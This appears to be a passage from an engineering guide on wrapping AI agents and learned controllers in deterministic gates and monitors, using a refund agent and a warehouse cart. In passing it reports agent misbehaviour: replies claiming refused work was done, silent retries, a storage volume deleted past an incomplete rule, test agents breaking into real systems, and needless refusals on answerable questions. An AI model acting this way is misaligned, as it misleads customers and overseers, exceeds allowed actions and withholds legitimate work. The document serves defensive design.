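The table shows how the gate handles five requests, assuming the customer has had no other refunds.

| Request | What the records show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $40 for a jacket | Customer's own order, $40 paid, delivered 12 days ago | Allowed |
| $40 for a jacket | Another customer's order | Refused |
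| $40 for a jacket | Customer's own order, $25 already refunded | Refused; $15 remains |
| −$40 for a jacket | Customer's own order | Refused |
| $90 for a coat | Customer's own order, $90 paid, delivered 5 days ago | Held for a colleague |

Negative amounts are worth checking because simple rules often fail to exclude them. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example policy that lets a named user process refunds when the amount is less than 500. Read literally, that condition accepts −40, so the refund tool would have to reject negative amounts itself.

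The gate's messages should also be worded carefully, because the model may repeat them to the customer. If the model requests another customer's order, the gate should return a message that this account has no such order, which reveals nothing about who placed it.

An approval should also work only once. In Yu and colleagues' system, each attempted change uses up the user's confirmation. In one test, a booking failed because of a formatting error and the agent silently retried it. The gate blocked the retry because the agent might have changed the details after the customer agreed. The refund gate can be less strict if it ties the approval to one idempotency key and one exact amount. A worker can then safely repeat the same request after a crash, but the agent can't use the approval for a different refund.

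### Ten small refunds and two simultaneous ones

A limit of $50 per call doesn't limit the total. On a $500 order, the agent can request ten refunds of $50. Each is within the limit, and together they don't exceed the price paid, so without the customer total the shop would pay out $500 with no colleague involved. With the customer total, the third request goes to a colleague, and automatic payments stop at $100.

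AWS's example has the same weakness, since ten refunds of $499 come to $4,990. The conditions AWS describes can refer to the tool's parameters and the user's login token, neither of which contains a running total. The shop would have to keep the total elsewhere, for instance in the refund tool.

A customer can open several accounts, so the shop also needs a daily limit for all automatic refunds. It pays about 1,000 claims a month automatically, at no more than $50 each, or at most about $1,670 a day on average. A limit of $3,000 would leave room for busy days and cap the loss if another check were wrong.

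A correct total can still lead to errors when two workers use it at the same time. Suppose a customer has received $60 this month and sends two $40 claims on different orders.

1. Worker A reads the total, $60, and calculates that another $40 brings it to exactly $100.
2. Worker B reads the same total before A has changed it and gets the same answer.
3. Both workers pay, and the total reaches $140.

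Both checks were correct when the workers made them. The idempotency keys that prevent a second payment after a retry don't help, because these are separate claims with separate keys.

To prevent this, the check and the change to the total must be one transaction, a group of database operations that takes effect as a whole or not at all and that other workers can't interrupt. For example, the gate can send the database a single instruction to add $40 to this customer's total if the result is no more than $100. The database handles the instructions for the two claims one after the other, so the second fails and its claim goes to a colleague.

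The transaction has to protect the record the limit applies to. Locking the order would not work here, because the two workers would lock different orders and both pass the customer check.

The transaction can't include the payment itself, so it reserves the $40 before the worker pays. If the payment service definitely rejects the payment, code releases the reservation. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays until someone finds out whether the payment went through.

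### Four hand-written gates for an airline

Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. The score depends mainly on whether the database is correct at the end. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request. The cancellation tool, for example, checks that a booking exists but not that the policy allows the agent to cancel it. When the agent ran without gates, 78% of its failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error.

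One gate checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. The other three blocked incorrect baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent had not read. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and attempted each of 50 tasks five times. Successes rose from 74 to 105 of 250 attempts (29.6% to 42.0%), and the share of tasks that succeeded in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. In a replication with 15 new attempts per task, the success rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

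Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked at least one call. The success rate on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which may be due to chance.

The gates differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared the refused calls with the benchmark's reference solutions. The cancellation gate refused 161 calls, none of which appeared in a reference solution, so its precision was 100%. The baggage gate refused 42 calls, but 40 of them should have been allowed, so its precision was 5%. It was also deterministic, so it repeated its mistake consistently. When Reddy and colleagues removed gates one at a time from a larger set of five, only removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate.

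With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. That result is less certain, because nobody has replicated it and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The agent also did worse than before on three tasks where gates refused calls.

The replication used new attempts at the same 50 tasks, so it doesn't show how the gates would perform on unfamiliar requests. The refusal messages may also have contributed to the gain by showing the agent what was wrong.

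Gates did not improve success in the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of the rules. On eight of those tasks, success fell from 40 to 37 of 64 attempts. The difference could be chance, and a bug in a gate explained most of it. If the shop owns the refund tool, the simplest place for these checks is inside the tool.

### Gates compiled from a written policy

An engineer has to write and maintain gates like these by hand. Yu and colleagues' system instead has a language model read each clause of a policy and propose rules, using a fixed list of conditions. It does this five times and keeps the rules that appear in a majority of the runs. Ordinary code then checks the rules for defects, and the finished gate runs without a model.

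The checks are necessary because the model can turn a reasonable policy clause into a rule that is impossible to satisfy. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have continued past that point. The code repairs such a rule by unblocking the tools that can satisfy its condition. It examines one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that each block the tool the other needs.

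In a separate run without checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. The checks miss rules that can work but have the wrong meaning. For example, the model turned a telecom policy into a rule against requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is when a company needs to request it. Yu and colleagues detected the error by applying the rule to recorded conversations. It would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in the successful ones.

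The compiled gates were then tested on τ²-bench, using a model with 26 billion parameters. Violations were counted using a separate set of hand-written rules. A safe completion is a conversation in which the agent completes its task without a violation.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violations among them | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
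| Successful conversations | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Safe completions | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

With the gate, the airline agent made only a third as many changes but completed more tasks safely. The gate therefore wasn't simply preventing useful work, though one that refused everything would also bring violations to zero. In retail, the number of changes hardly fell, but violations fell by almost four-fifths.

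The airline result may not transfer to a shop, though. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, database changes fell from 413 to 28 while success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. At least 89 of the 117 successful conversations, out of 250 in total, therefore made no database changes. In many of these tasks, the right answer is evidently to turn the customer down. A gate will look better in the airline test than in a shop where most people asking for a refund deserve one, so the retail figures are a better guide for the refund agent.

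The retail gain depends on how one reads the policy's confirmation rule. Yu and colleagues counted a violation when an agent made two changes after a single "yes". If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the safe completion rate was 47.1% without the gate, and the gate added only 0.7 points. The airline gain remains significant under either reading.

The violation counts also depend on the hand-written rules. A second language model judged a sample of 160 calls and agreed with those rules only about half the time. Most of the disagreements concerned the confirmation rule or were mistakes by the judging model, but three exposed violations that the rules had missed. Yu and colleagues added two rules to catch such violations. This raised the retail violation rate with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%, because the compiled gate had no rules for those two policy clauses and let the calls through.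 The gate also wrongly refused some cabin upgrades, and the hand-written rules contained the same misreading of the policy. All three authors work for the company that built the system, and they have published the rules and policies but not the system's code.

In tests with planted instructions, the gates stopped most harmful calls but allowed some payments to recipients the account already knew.

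### When a gate makes a difference

A gate improves results only if the agent attempts actions the gate should refuse. Reddy and colleagues approximate the overall gain as the share of cases in which a gate refuses something multiplied by the gain in those cases. In their main test, the 26 of 50 tasks with a refusal gained 19.2 points each, which accounts for 10 points of the overall 12.4-point gain.

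*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested one gate for the same airline policy with two models. With the gate, Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from 39% to 54%. Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller but newer model, did no better with the gate, because only 3.5% of its conversations included an attempted action that the gate could catch. A builder therefore can't predict the benefit from a model's size. A gate that rarely refuses anything may still be worth keeping if a violation would do as much harm as deleting a live database.

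Zhang and colleagues also compared enforcement with weaker ways of using the same kind of information. They gave an agent a project with ten steps, some of which depended on others, and had a simulated user ask for the steps out of order. Sometimes the user mentioned a finished step again without asking the agent to repeat it. They ran each method 128 times with Qwen3-235B and counted a run as successful only if the agent made no mistakes.

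| What the agent received | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% |
| An accurate checklist of finished and blocked steps | 55% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instruction, with a gate that refused violations | 98% |

The agent often repeated a finished step even when the checklist marked it as done. A refund agent could similarly issue a second refund when a customer asks where the first one is. When Zhang and colleagues let the model reason before each reply, the gate no longer did significantly better than the instructions alone.

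Enforcement also depends on accurate records. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the gate's record of the project, success fell from 98% to 72% with about 0.8 errors per run, and to 41% with about 1.9. The agent can't overrule a gate that is wrong, as it could a checklist. If an order's delivery date were recorded incorrectly, the refund gate would refuse every valid claim on that order, so colleagues need a way to correct the record.

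The gate also has to notify the agent of a refusal immediately. In one test, the gate sent Qwen3.6-35B refusal notices only on the next turn, and 70 of 86 replies containing refused work read as if the work had been done. Sending the notice in the same turn eliminated the problem. Without it, the refund agent could promise a customer a refund that the gate had just blocked.

Some agents keep trying after a refusal. On one airline task, Reddy and colleagues' agent repeatedly hit the same gate and failed all five attempts. Stopping an agent too soon can also be harmful. Elkoussy and Perez found that blocking with a warning made five of seven models follow a set procedure more closely, while ending the run after repeated violations was the worst setting for four. The refund agent can have a couple of chances to correct its request before the conversation goes to a colleague, who can still help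 the customer.

### What a gate cannot decide

A gate can check whether a refund is permitted, but not whether the customer wanted it. If a customer has bought two jackets and the agent refunds the wrong one, the order, date and amount may all pass. Zhang and colleagues found this problem when a request named two permitted steps, because their gate accepted whichever one the agent chose. In *Think Before You Act*, 42 of 101 incorrect changes in a development set failed none of the policy questions, because those questions covered the airline's rules and not the customer's request. The shop can reduce such errors by asking the customer to confirm the item and amount with a click. The gate can then check that the customer clicked and that the refund matches what they confirmed.

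Other rules, like the one on damage in photos, require judgement. No database field shows whether a customer is lying or whether a late parcel justifies a goodwill payment. Reddy and colleagues' method likewise excludes rules that need legal interpretation or human judgement.

A second model can judge such questions, but its answers are uncertain too. JevAct combines code that checks recorded facts with a model that answers questions about the conversation. In a single run of the airline tasks with GPT-4.1, the success rate was 50% without checks, 57.1% with the judging model alone, 68% with code alone and 72% with both. Sending every change back once without checking it also gave 50%, so the extra attempt alone did not explain the gain for this agent. The difference between code alone and both together is two tasks out of 50, which could easily be chance.

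Enforcing a model's judgement can make results worse. Zhang and colleagues used PM-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent must recognise from text when to carry out an earlier intention. Qwen3.6-35B scored 63% with no help, 72% with a checklist, and 55% when a gate enforced the model's own judgement of what was due. The gate refused about 22 choices per run, and 17 of them were correct. In the refund agent, a judging model could send a doubtful claim to a colleague, but it should not be able to override the limits in code.

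A gate also can't make an agent act. Suppose the policy requires a confirmation email after every refund. The agent might still send one at any point before the job ends, so no single call breaks the rule. Elkoussy and Perez check such rules after the run, when code can detect an omission but it is too late to prevent it. The shop can avoid the problem by making the email a fixed workflow step that code runs as soon as the payment service confirms the refund.

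## Calculating the reliability of the whole system

The cart's monitor and the refund gate are much easier to test than the models they limit. An engineer can therefore measure separately how often a model needs stopping and how often the limit fails to stop it, then multiply the two rates to estimate how often the whole system fails. The estimate depends on what counts as a failure and on whether the two kinds of failure are independent.

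### Harm, failed tasks and lost time

The cart causes harm if it hits a shelf, fails its task if it delivers a box to the wrong aisle, and loses availability if it stands still with nothing in the way. For the refund agent, the equivalents are paying someone who is owed nothing, misreading what a customer wants, and making a valid claim wait for a colleague. A limit usually reduces harm but also lowers availability.

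A single score hides this trade-off. *AM-Bench* (2026) reports an agent's success, completion and compliance separately, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) advises setting a minimum for each measure before testing starts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average.

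### The cart's accident rate

Suppose the planner does something that would end in a collision once in 100 hours. Each of these events is a demand on the limit. Suppose also that the limit fails once in 1,000 demands, which is its probability of failure on demand. If the failures are independent, the accident rate is

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000 per hour

A warehouse with 50 carts, each running 4,000 hours a year, would have two accidents a year.

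Measuring the two rates separately also greatly reduces the testing needed. By the 3/n bound, showing this accident rate directly would take about 300,000 hours of driving without a collision. Showing that the limit fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 demands, which engineers can stage by sending the cart at obstacles. A few thousand hours of ordinary driving contain dozens of demands, enough for a fair estimate of how often they occur. When the supplier retrains the planner, the engineer only has to measure the demand rate again, provided the new planner makes the same kinds of mistake.

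### When one fault disables both

The multiplication also assumes that whatever misleads the planner leaves the limit working. Suppose 2% of demands come from a fault in a sensor that the planner and the monitor share, such as dust on a laser scanner that hides a shelf from both. This is a common-cause failure, one fault that disables both the learned component and the protection around it. The limit fails on all of these demands and on one in 1,000 of the others, so its probability of failure on demand is

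0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.021

The accident rate is 21 times what it was before, so the 50 carts have about 42 accidents a year instead of two. The table shows how much various improvements would help.

| Cart | Hours per accident |
|---|---|
| No shared fault | 100,000 |
| Shared fault causes 2% of demands | 4,800 |
| Same, but the limit otherwise fails a tenth as often | 5,000 |
| Same, but the planner makes half as many mistakes of its own | 4,900 |
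| Same, but a second kind of sensor reveals nine in ten of the shared faults | 33,400 |

Improving the planner or the monitor barely improves the system's reliability while they share the sensor. The shared fault is also hard to find through test driving. It occurs once in 5,000 hours, so a builder would need about 15,000 hours for a 95% chance of seeing it. Engineers therefore search the design for anything the two parts share, including power supplies, clocks and software libraries.

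### False stops

The monitor checks the cart 200 times a second, or 720,000 times an hour. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the cart stops needlessly 0.72 times an hour, or about once every 83 minutes. The planner needs the monitor to intervene only 0.01 times an hour, so staff would see 72 false stops for every real one. The 120 ms time-out chosen earlier adds another 0.9 needless stops an hour. If each restart takes two minutes, the cart loses more than three minutes of every hour.

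Extra monitors can reduce accidents, false stops or both, depending on how the builder combines them. The table assumes that each monitor has its own sensor, that all failures are independent and that the brakes always work.

| Arrangement | Failures on demand | False stops per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1 in 1,000 | 0.72 |
| Two monitors, either can stop the cart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.44 |
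| Two monitors, both must agree | 1 in 500 | Almost none |
| Three monitors, two must agree | 1 in 333,000 | Almost none |

A cheaper option is to have one monitor wait for two alarms in a row. This delays braking by 5 ms, or 1 cm of travel at top speed. The second check would eliminate nearly all false stops if successive false alarms were independent, but a reflection from plastic wrapping can easily last longer than 5 ms. If one false alarm in ten continues into the next check, the cart still stops needlessly about once every 14 hours.

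### Safety integrity levels

The industrial standard IEC 61508 sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, distinguishes what a function has to do, such as stopping the cart before it reaches an obstacle, from how likely it is to do it. The SIL describes this likelihood. The measure used depends on whether demands on the function are rare, which the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs gives as at most one a year.

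| Level | Rare demands: probability of failure on demand | Frequent demands: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The cart produces about 40 demands a year, so the right-hand column applies, and the SIL depends on how often the limit breaks. Suppose it breaks unnoticed once in 10,000 hours and staff test it every 20 hours. A broken limit then goes unnoticed for ten hours on average, so the limit is out of action 0.1% of the time and fails on about one demand in 1,000. That proportion looks like SIL 2, but the limit's rate of 10⁻⁴ failures per hour is ten times too high even for SIL 1.

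The dangerous failure rates of all the parts in the chain add up, as Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* explains. If the sensor, the monitor and the brakes each have 4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, each is within the SIL 2 band, but their total is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only SIL 1.

A low failure rate isn't enough to qualify a system for a safety integrity level. ABB, which makes industrial control equipment, says that an assessor must also consider the system's architecture and its systematic capability, which concerns protection against design errors. Design errors matter most for software because it doesn't wear out. For example, a refund gate that doesn't exclude negative amounts fails on all negative amounts and only on those. Its probability of failure on demand therefore depends on which requests arrive, and it rises once a customer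 discovers the error.

### Fifty steps with a check on each

The earlier 50-step job, with each step right 99% of the time, succeeds in 61% of runs. Suppose code checks every step and catches 90% of the errors, and the agent can always repair the errors caught. The error rate per step then falls to 0.1%, and 95% of runs succeed (0.999⁵⁰). The table compares this with less favourable cases.

| What happens to errors | Run correct | Run finishes with an error | Run goes to a person |
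|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 60.5% | 39.5% | 0% |
| Check catches 90%, and the run stops | 60.5% | 3.1% | 36.4% |
| Check catches 90%, and half the repairs work | 75.9% | 3.9% | 20.2% |
| Check catches 90%, and every repair works | 95.1% | 4.9% | 0% |

Stopping at every detected error prevents the most harm but sends more than a third of the runs to a person. Repairing errors lets more runs finish, including some with errors that the check missed. The success rate of repairs should therefore be measured separately, especially because Thompson found that some models did worse on their second attempt than on their first.

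These figures assume that errors at different steps are independent, and real agents can do much better than this predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs that required calls to simulated business software, first as single subtasks and then in chains of up to 20. Multiplying the single-subtask success rates predicted that 41.4% of the longest chains would succeed, but 74.4% did. Both percentages exclude two groups of tasks containing chains that no model passed. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not recheck every intermediate result. Wan and colleagues also think that failures cluster, because a model that copes with the early part of a job tends to cope with the rest.

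An engineer who assumes that failures are independent will tend to underestimate the reliability of a long workflow and overestimate that of a pair of protections. If an agent's errors are all concentrated in a few runs, the other runs contain none, so more runs succeed than the engineer would predict. But if the planner and the monitor fail at the same moments, the monitor is useless when it is needed to protect the cart.

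Wan and colleagues also found that 77% of the failed 20-subtask runs left the software in the correct final state but reported the result wrongly. Nearly all of these runs came from two of the simulated environments. The refund agent would fail this way if it paid the right amount but told the customer the wrong one. Code can prevent this by filling in the amount itself.

### Succeeding every time

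An average success rate doesn't show how reliably an agent can repeat a success. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks, whereas pass@k requires only one success. Pass@k may suit a programmer who can discard bad attempts, but pass^k is more relevant to a shop whose agent pays refunds, because the shop can't simply discard a mistaken payment.

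After s successes in n attempts, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k of the s successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of eight successes in ten attempts, for which pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. One more success would raise the estimate to 9/45, or 20%, so ten attempts are too few to estimate pass^8 for a single task.

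*EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on questions about changes in land that required analysing decades of satellite data. Each model answered every question three times. The fourth column of the table is the one-run score cubed, which is what pass^3 would be if all questions were equally hard for the model and the runs were independent.

| Model | One run | All three runs (pass^3) | One-run score cubed | Right in only one or two runs, of 226 questions |
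|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 85.4% | 70.0% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 88.6% | 84.1% | 69.6% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 77.0% | 53.1% | 18 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 80.7% | 68.1% | 52.6% | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62.1% | 41.2% | 23.9% | 83 |

The strongest models mostly fail on the same questions each time, which helps a builder who can identify those questions and send them elsewhere. Astra and DeepSeek Flash did almost equally well in single runs, but DeepSeek Flash was inconsistent on nearly three times as many questions. Some of Astra's failures were refusals. On questions about what was on the ground, it answered in 39% of its runs that the evidence was insufficient, although most of these questions were answerable. In a refund agent, such refusals would reduce availability but do little harm.

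In Wan and colleagues' tests of 19 models, pass@5 scores ranged from 85% to 92% and pass^5 scores from 42% to 86%. The leading models' pass^5 scores were only 1.8 to 3.8 points below their average scores. On harder work, current models repeat their successes much less often. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), which asks agents to work out and rebuild electronic circuits, Opus 5.5 passed both of two runs on 33.3% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 27.8%.

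Customer service results are older or come from smaller models. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) cites a 2024 result in which GPT-4o's success rate was 60% for a single attempt but 25% for succeeding in all eight attempts (pass^8). On τ²-bench's retail tasks, *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that a specially trained 32-billion-parameter model scored 81.6% for a single attempt and 56.1% for succeeding in all four. A shop that had seen only the single-attempt score might reasonably expect more consistent results.

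Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of 26 airline customer-service tasks and 165 general research tasks. They concluded that consistency remained low and that 24 months of new models had brought only small gains in overall reliability. Their strict measure of consistency gives a task with success rate p a score of (2p − 1)², so an agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Their finding therefore doesn't contradict the small losses among Wan and colleagues' leading models. On the customer-service tasks, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, according to the language model that judged them.

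An average pass rate can stay the same while results on individual tasks change. *ComponentBench* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed from pass to fail or vice versa.

### What voting adds

Since repeated runs differ, a builder might take the majority answer. If nine runs are independent and each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong in 0.09% of cases. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) adds a shared-failure state to this calculation, in which the runs have a different error rate. If that state occurs in 2% of cases and makes each run wrong 90% of the time, the majority is wrong in 2.1% of cases, or 23 times as often. More votes cannot remove this error, because most runs are wrong whenever the shared failure occurs.

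Using a different random seed for each run doesn't make the errors independent, although *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes it does. A seed changes only the sampling, and every run still uses the same model to read the same misleading email. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where models predicted how individual people would vote, Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, so extra runs could hardly correct its mistakes.

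Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of questions and 60% on another. More accurate models agreed more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

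Repeated runs may be more useful for identifying uncertain answers than for correcting them. Mehta had four models answer 200 questions that required several searches, with ten runs each. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points. For three of the models, answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy from 74–82% in single runs to 87–88%, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. The fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, gained little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved consistently across runs in 61% of its wrong answers, and checking for agreement cannot expose those errors.

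The refund agent could judge each photo three times and send it to a colleague if the judgments differ, provided the shop can afford the extra reviews. Each run must produce only an opinion or a proposed tool call, because if all three runs could issue refunds, the shop might pay the same refund three times.

### A million steps without an error

Voting worked far better in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The paper's system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move counts as failure.

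MAKER gives each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which receives only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It repeats the call until one answer leads every other by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

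The table uses an error rate of one in 1,000 per vote, about what Meyerson and colleagues report for short responses.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a move is wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The required vote lead grows only logarithmically with the number of moves, so very long tasks need few extra votes. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and their run finished without a wrong move.

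The formula assumes that errors are independent. To make this nearly true, MAKER discards any response that is too long or badly formatted, because such responses often contained confused reasoning. When the software tried to repair the format instead, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence would predict. Even with the long and badly formatted responses discarded, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

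*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) applies the theory of error-correcting codes to agents. It recommends using small steps and cross-checking each one, and cites MAKER as support. It adds that MAKER matches the theory only in structure, because MAKER relies on random repetition while the theory relies on deterministic checks.

The puzzle suits voting unusually well. Every move has one right answer, which follows from a strategy that Meyerson and colleagues put in the prompt. They acknowledge that a short program could make the same moves, but they wanted to test whether models can carry out a known plan, and they leave finding the plan to future work. They also vote on each move before making the next, which keeps an early mistake from affecting later moves, whereas Mehta voted on the final answers of whole runs.

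Few of the refund agent's decisions resemble these moves. Code can already calculate the decisions that follow from a rule. The others, such as judging a photo, may include cases that the model gets wrong more often than right. In those cases p is below one half, and increasing k makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

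## Testing the limits and finding how they fail

Sending the cart at obstacles shows how often its limit fails. To find out why, engineers also use fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose and measuring how the scaffolding responds. Most of these tests don't need the learned component, since a short program can produce late or absurd outputs far more often than a trained model does.

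### Faults to inject

Someone has to write down what counts as a pass before the test. Otherwise, a cart that stops 30 cm too late may look like a success. The table uses the 120 ms time-out chosen earlier.

| Fault | How to cause it | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missing plan | Freeze the planner at 2 m/s | The cart begins to slow within 175 ms of the last snapshot and stops within 1.35 m |
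| Frozen monitor | Stop the monitor's code | The cart begins to slow within 65 ms of the last watchdog reset |
| Malformed plan | Send a speed that is not a number | The value never reaches the motors, and the cart treats the plan as missing |
| Extreme plan | Alternate between full speed and full reverse every 40 ms | Every command that reaches the motors keeps the cart in its recoverable region |
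| Sensor fault | Repeat an old laser scan with new timestamps | The cart brakes as if it had no scan |
| Malformed tool call | Request refunds of "forty", −$40 and $1 billion | No money moves, and the agent receives a reason each time |
| Missing records | Disconnect the order database | The gate refuses, and the claim waits in the queue |
| Lost reply | Let the payment service pay, then cut the connection | The customer receives exactly one refund |

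The malformed plan exposes a common mistake in coding limits. Software uses a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as 0/0, and checking whether NaN is larger or smaller than another number always gives "false". A clamp written as "if the speed is above the limit, lower it" therefore lets NaN through, while a check written as "accept the speed only if it is between zero and the limit" rejects it.

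The repeated scan is harder to detect because each copy looks valid. A working scanner's readings fluctuate slightly even when nothing moves, so a series of identical scans suggests a fault. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda without experiments, recommends that components report "unknown" or a degraded status when their data can't be trusted. The test can then check for that report as well as for braking.

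Crashes need a more systematic test. The refund workflow has seven steps: save the model's reading of the email, save the amount, save the request with its key, send the payment, save the confirmation, email the customer, and mark the job as completed. A test program stops the worker just before each step in turn and lets a second worker finish. It then repeats each test but also stops the second worker, before the same step or a later one, and lets a third worker finish. There are 7 runs with one crash and 28 with two, for a total of 35. A run passes if the payment service's records show exactly one $40 refund and the customer gets at least one confirmation email. A crash just after the email goes out may produce a second copy, which the shop can tolerate.

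### Replaying recorded outputs

In a replay, test software runs the real scaffolding in a simulation and supplies the recorded model outputs at their recorded times. The simulation controls the clock, the random numbers and the order of messages, and replaces the motors or the payment service. Two replays of the same recording should produce identical logs. If the logs differ, the code depends on something nobody recorded, such as the real clock or the order in which two threads finished.

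The builder can replay hundreds of awkward cases after every code change without paying for tokens. But recorded model outputs can't react to anything new. If a new monitor brakes earlier than the old one, the cart is no longer where the recorded plans assume it is. If a new gate refuses a call that the old one allowed, the recording doesn't show what the model would have tried next. The builder needs the live model to test what happens after a run departs from the recording.

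This weakness can also be useful. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) recorded a driving model's actions on an empty road, then replayed them with an obstacle present. The simulated car drove on as if its model had missed the obstacle, and every safety design in the comparison faced the same mistake.

### Searching for harmful sequences

A limit that passes all these tests may still allow a harmful sequence of permitted actions. Suppose the refund agent can also send a free replacement for a damaged item. The refund gate checks the amount, and the replacement gate checks the delivery date. If the agent refunds a $40 jacket and then sends a new one, both calls pass, and the customer gets both the refund and the replacement.

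To find such sequences, the builder writes conditions that must always hold, such as that refunds and replacements for an item never total more than its price. A program then generates sequences of tool calls and checks the conditions after each call. With six possible calls, there are 1,296 sequences of four, so the program can try them all. There are about 60 million sequences of ten, so it tries a random sample. About half of all ten-call sequences include a refund followed later by a replacement. But in a test shop with 100 items, the two calls would seldom concern the same item, so the program will find the fault sooner in one with only one or two items.

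When a condition fails, the program removes calls one at a time, as long as the failure still occurs, until only the refund and the replacement remain. It can also insert crashes, approvals and jumps in time between the calls. Ideally, different people write the conditions and the gate, because one person could put the same misreading of the policy into both. For the cart, the program can vary the obstacles, delays and braking strength, and generate new cases from those in which the cart stopped with the least room.

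The builder might require 100,000 generated cases to run without a violation after the latest change. These cases aren't a random sample of what customers do, so the 3/n bound doesn't apply and the result doesn't give a failure rate.

### Signs that a limit has failed

An incomplete rule can allow harm even when the log shows that every check passed. At PocketOS, the written rule covered git commands but not deleting a storage volume. Successful past conversations can reveal the opposite error, a rule that blocks legitimate work. Yu and colleagues found their faulty telecom rule this way. When staff correct a refund by hand, they should record whether the gate had allowed it, because several similar corrections to allowed refunds suggest a missing rule.

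A correct limit may also run in the wrong environment or with the wrong settings. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into real organisations' systems because the test environments were misconfigured. Every time an agent is about to start, code can check for such errors by sending a request that the gate must refuse, such as a refund of −$1 on a dummy order, and trying to reach an outside address that should be blocked. If either attempt succeeds, the agent doesn't start.

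Backups deteriorate unnoticed when nobody uses them. From 2 m/s, the cart should stop 1.1 m after a brake command, including the 10 cm it travels while the brakes engage. If a routine test measures 1.35 m, the brakes now slow the cart at 1.6 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², and the monitor's speed limits are too high.

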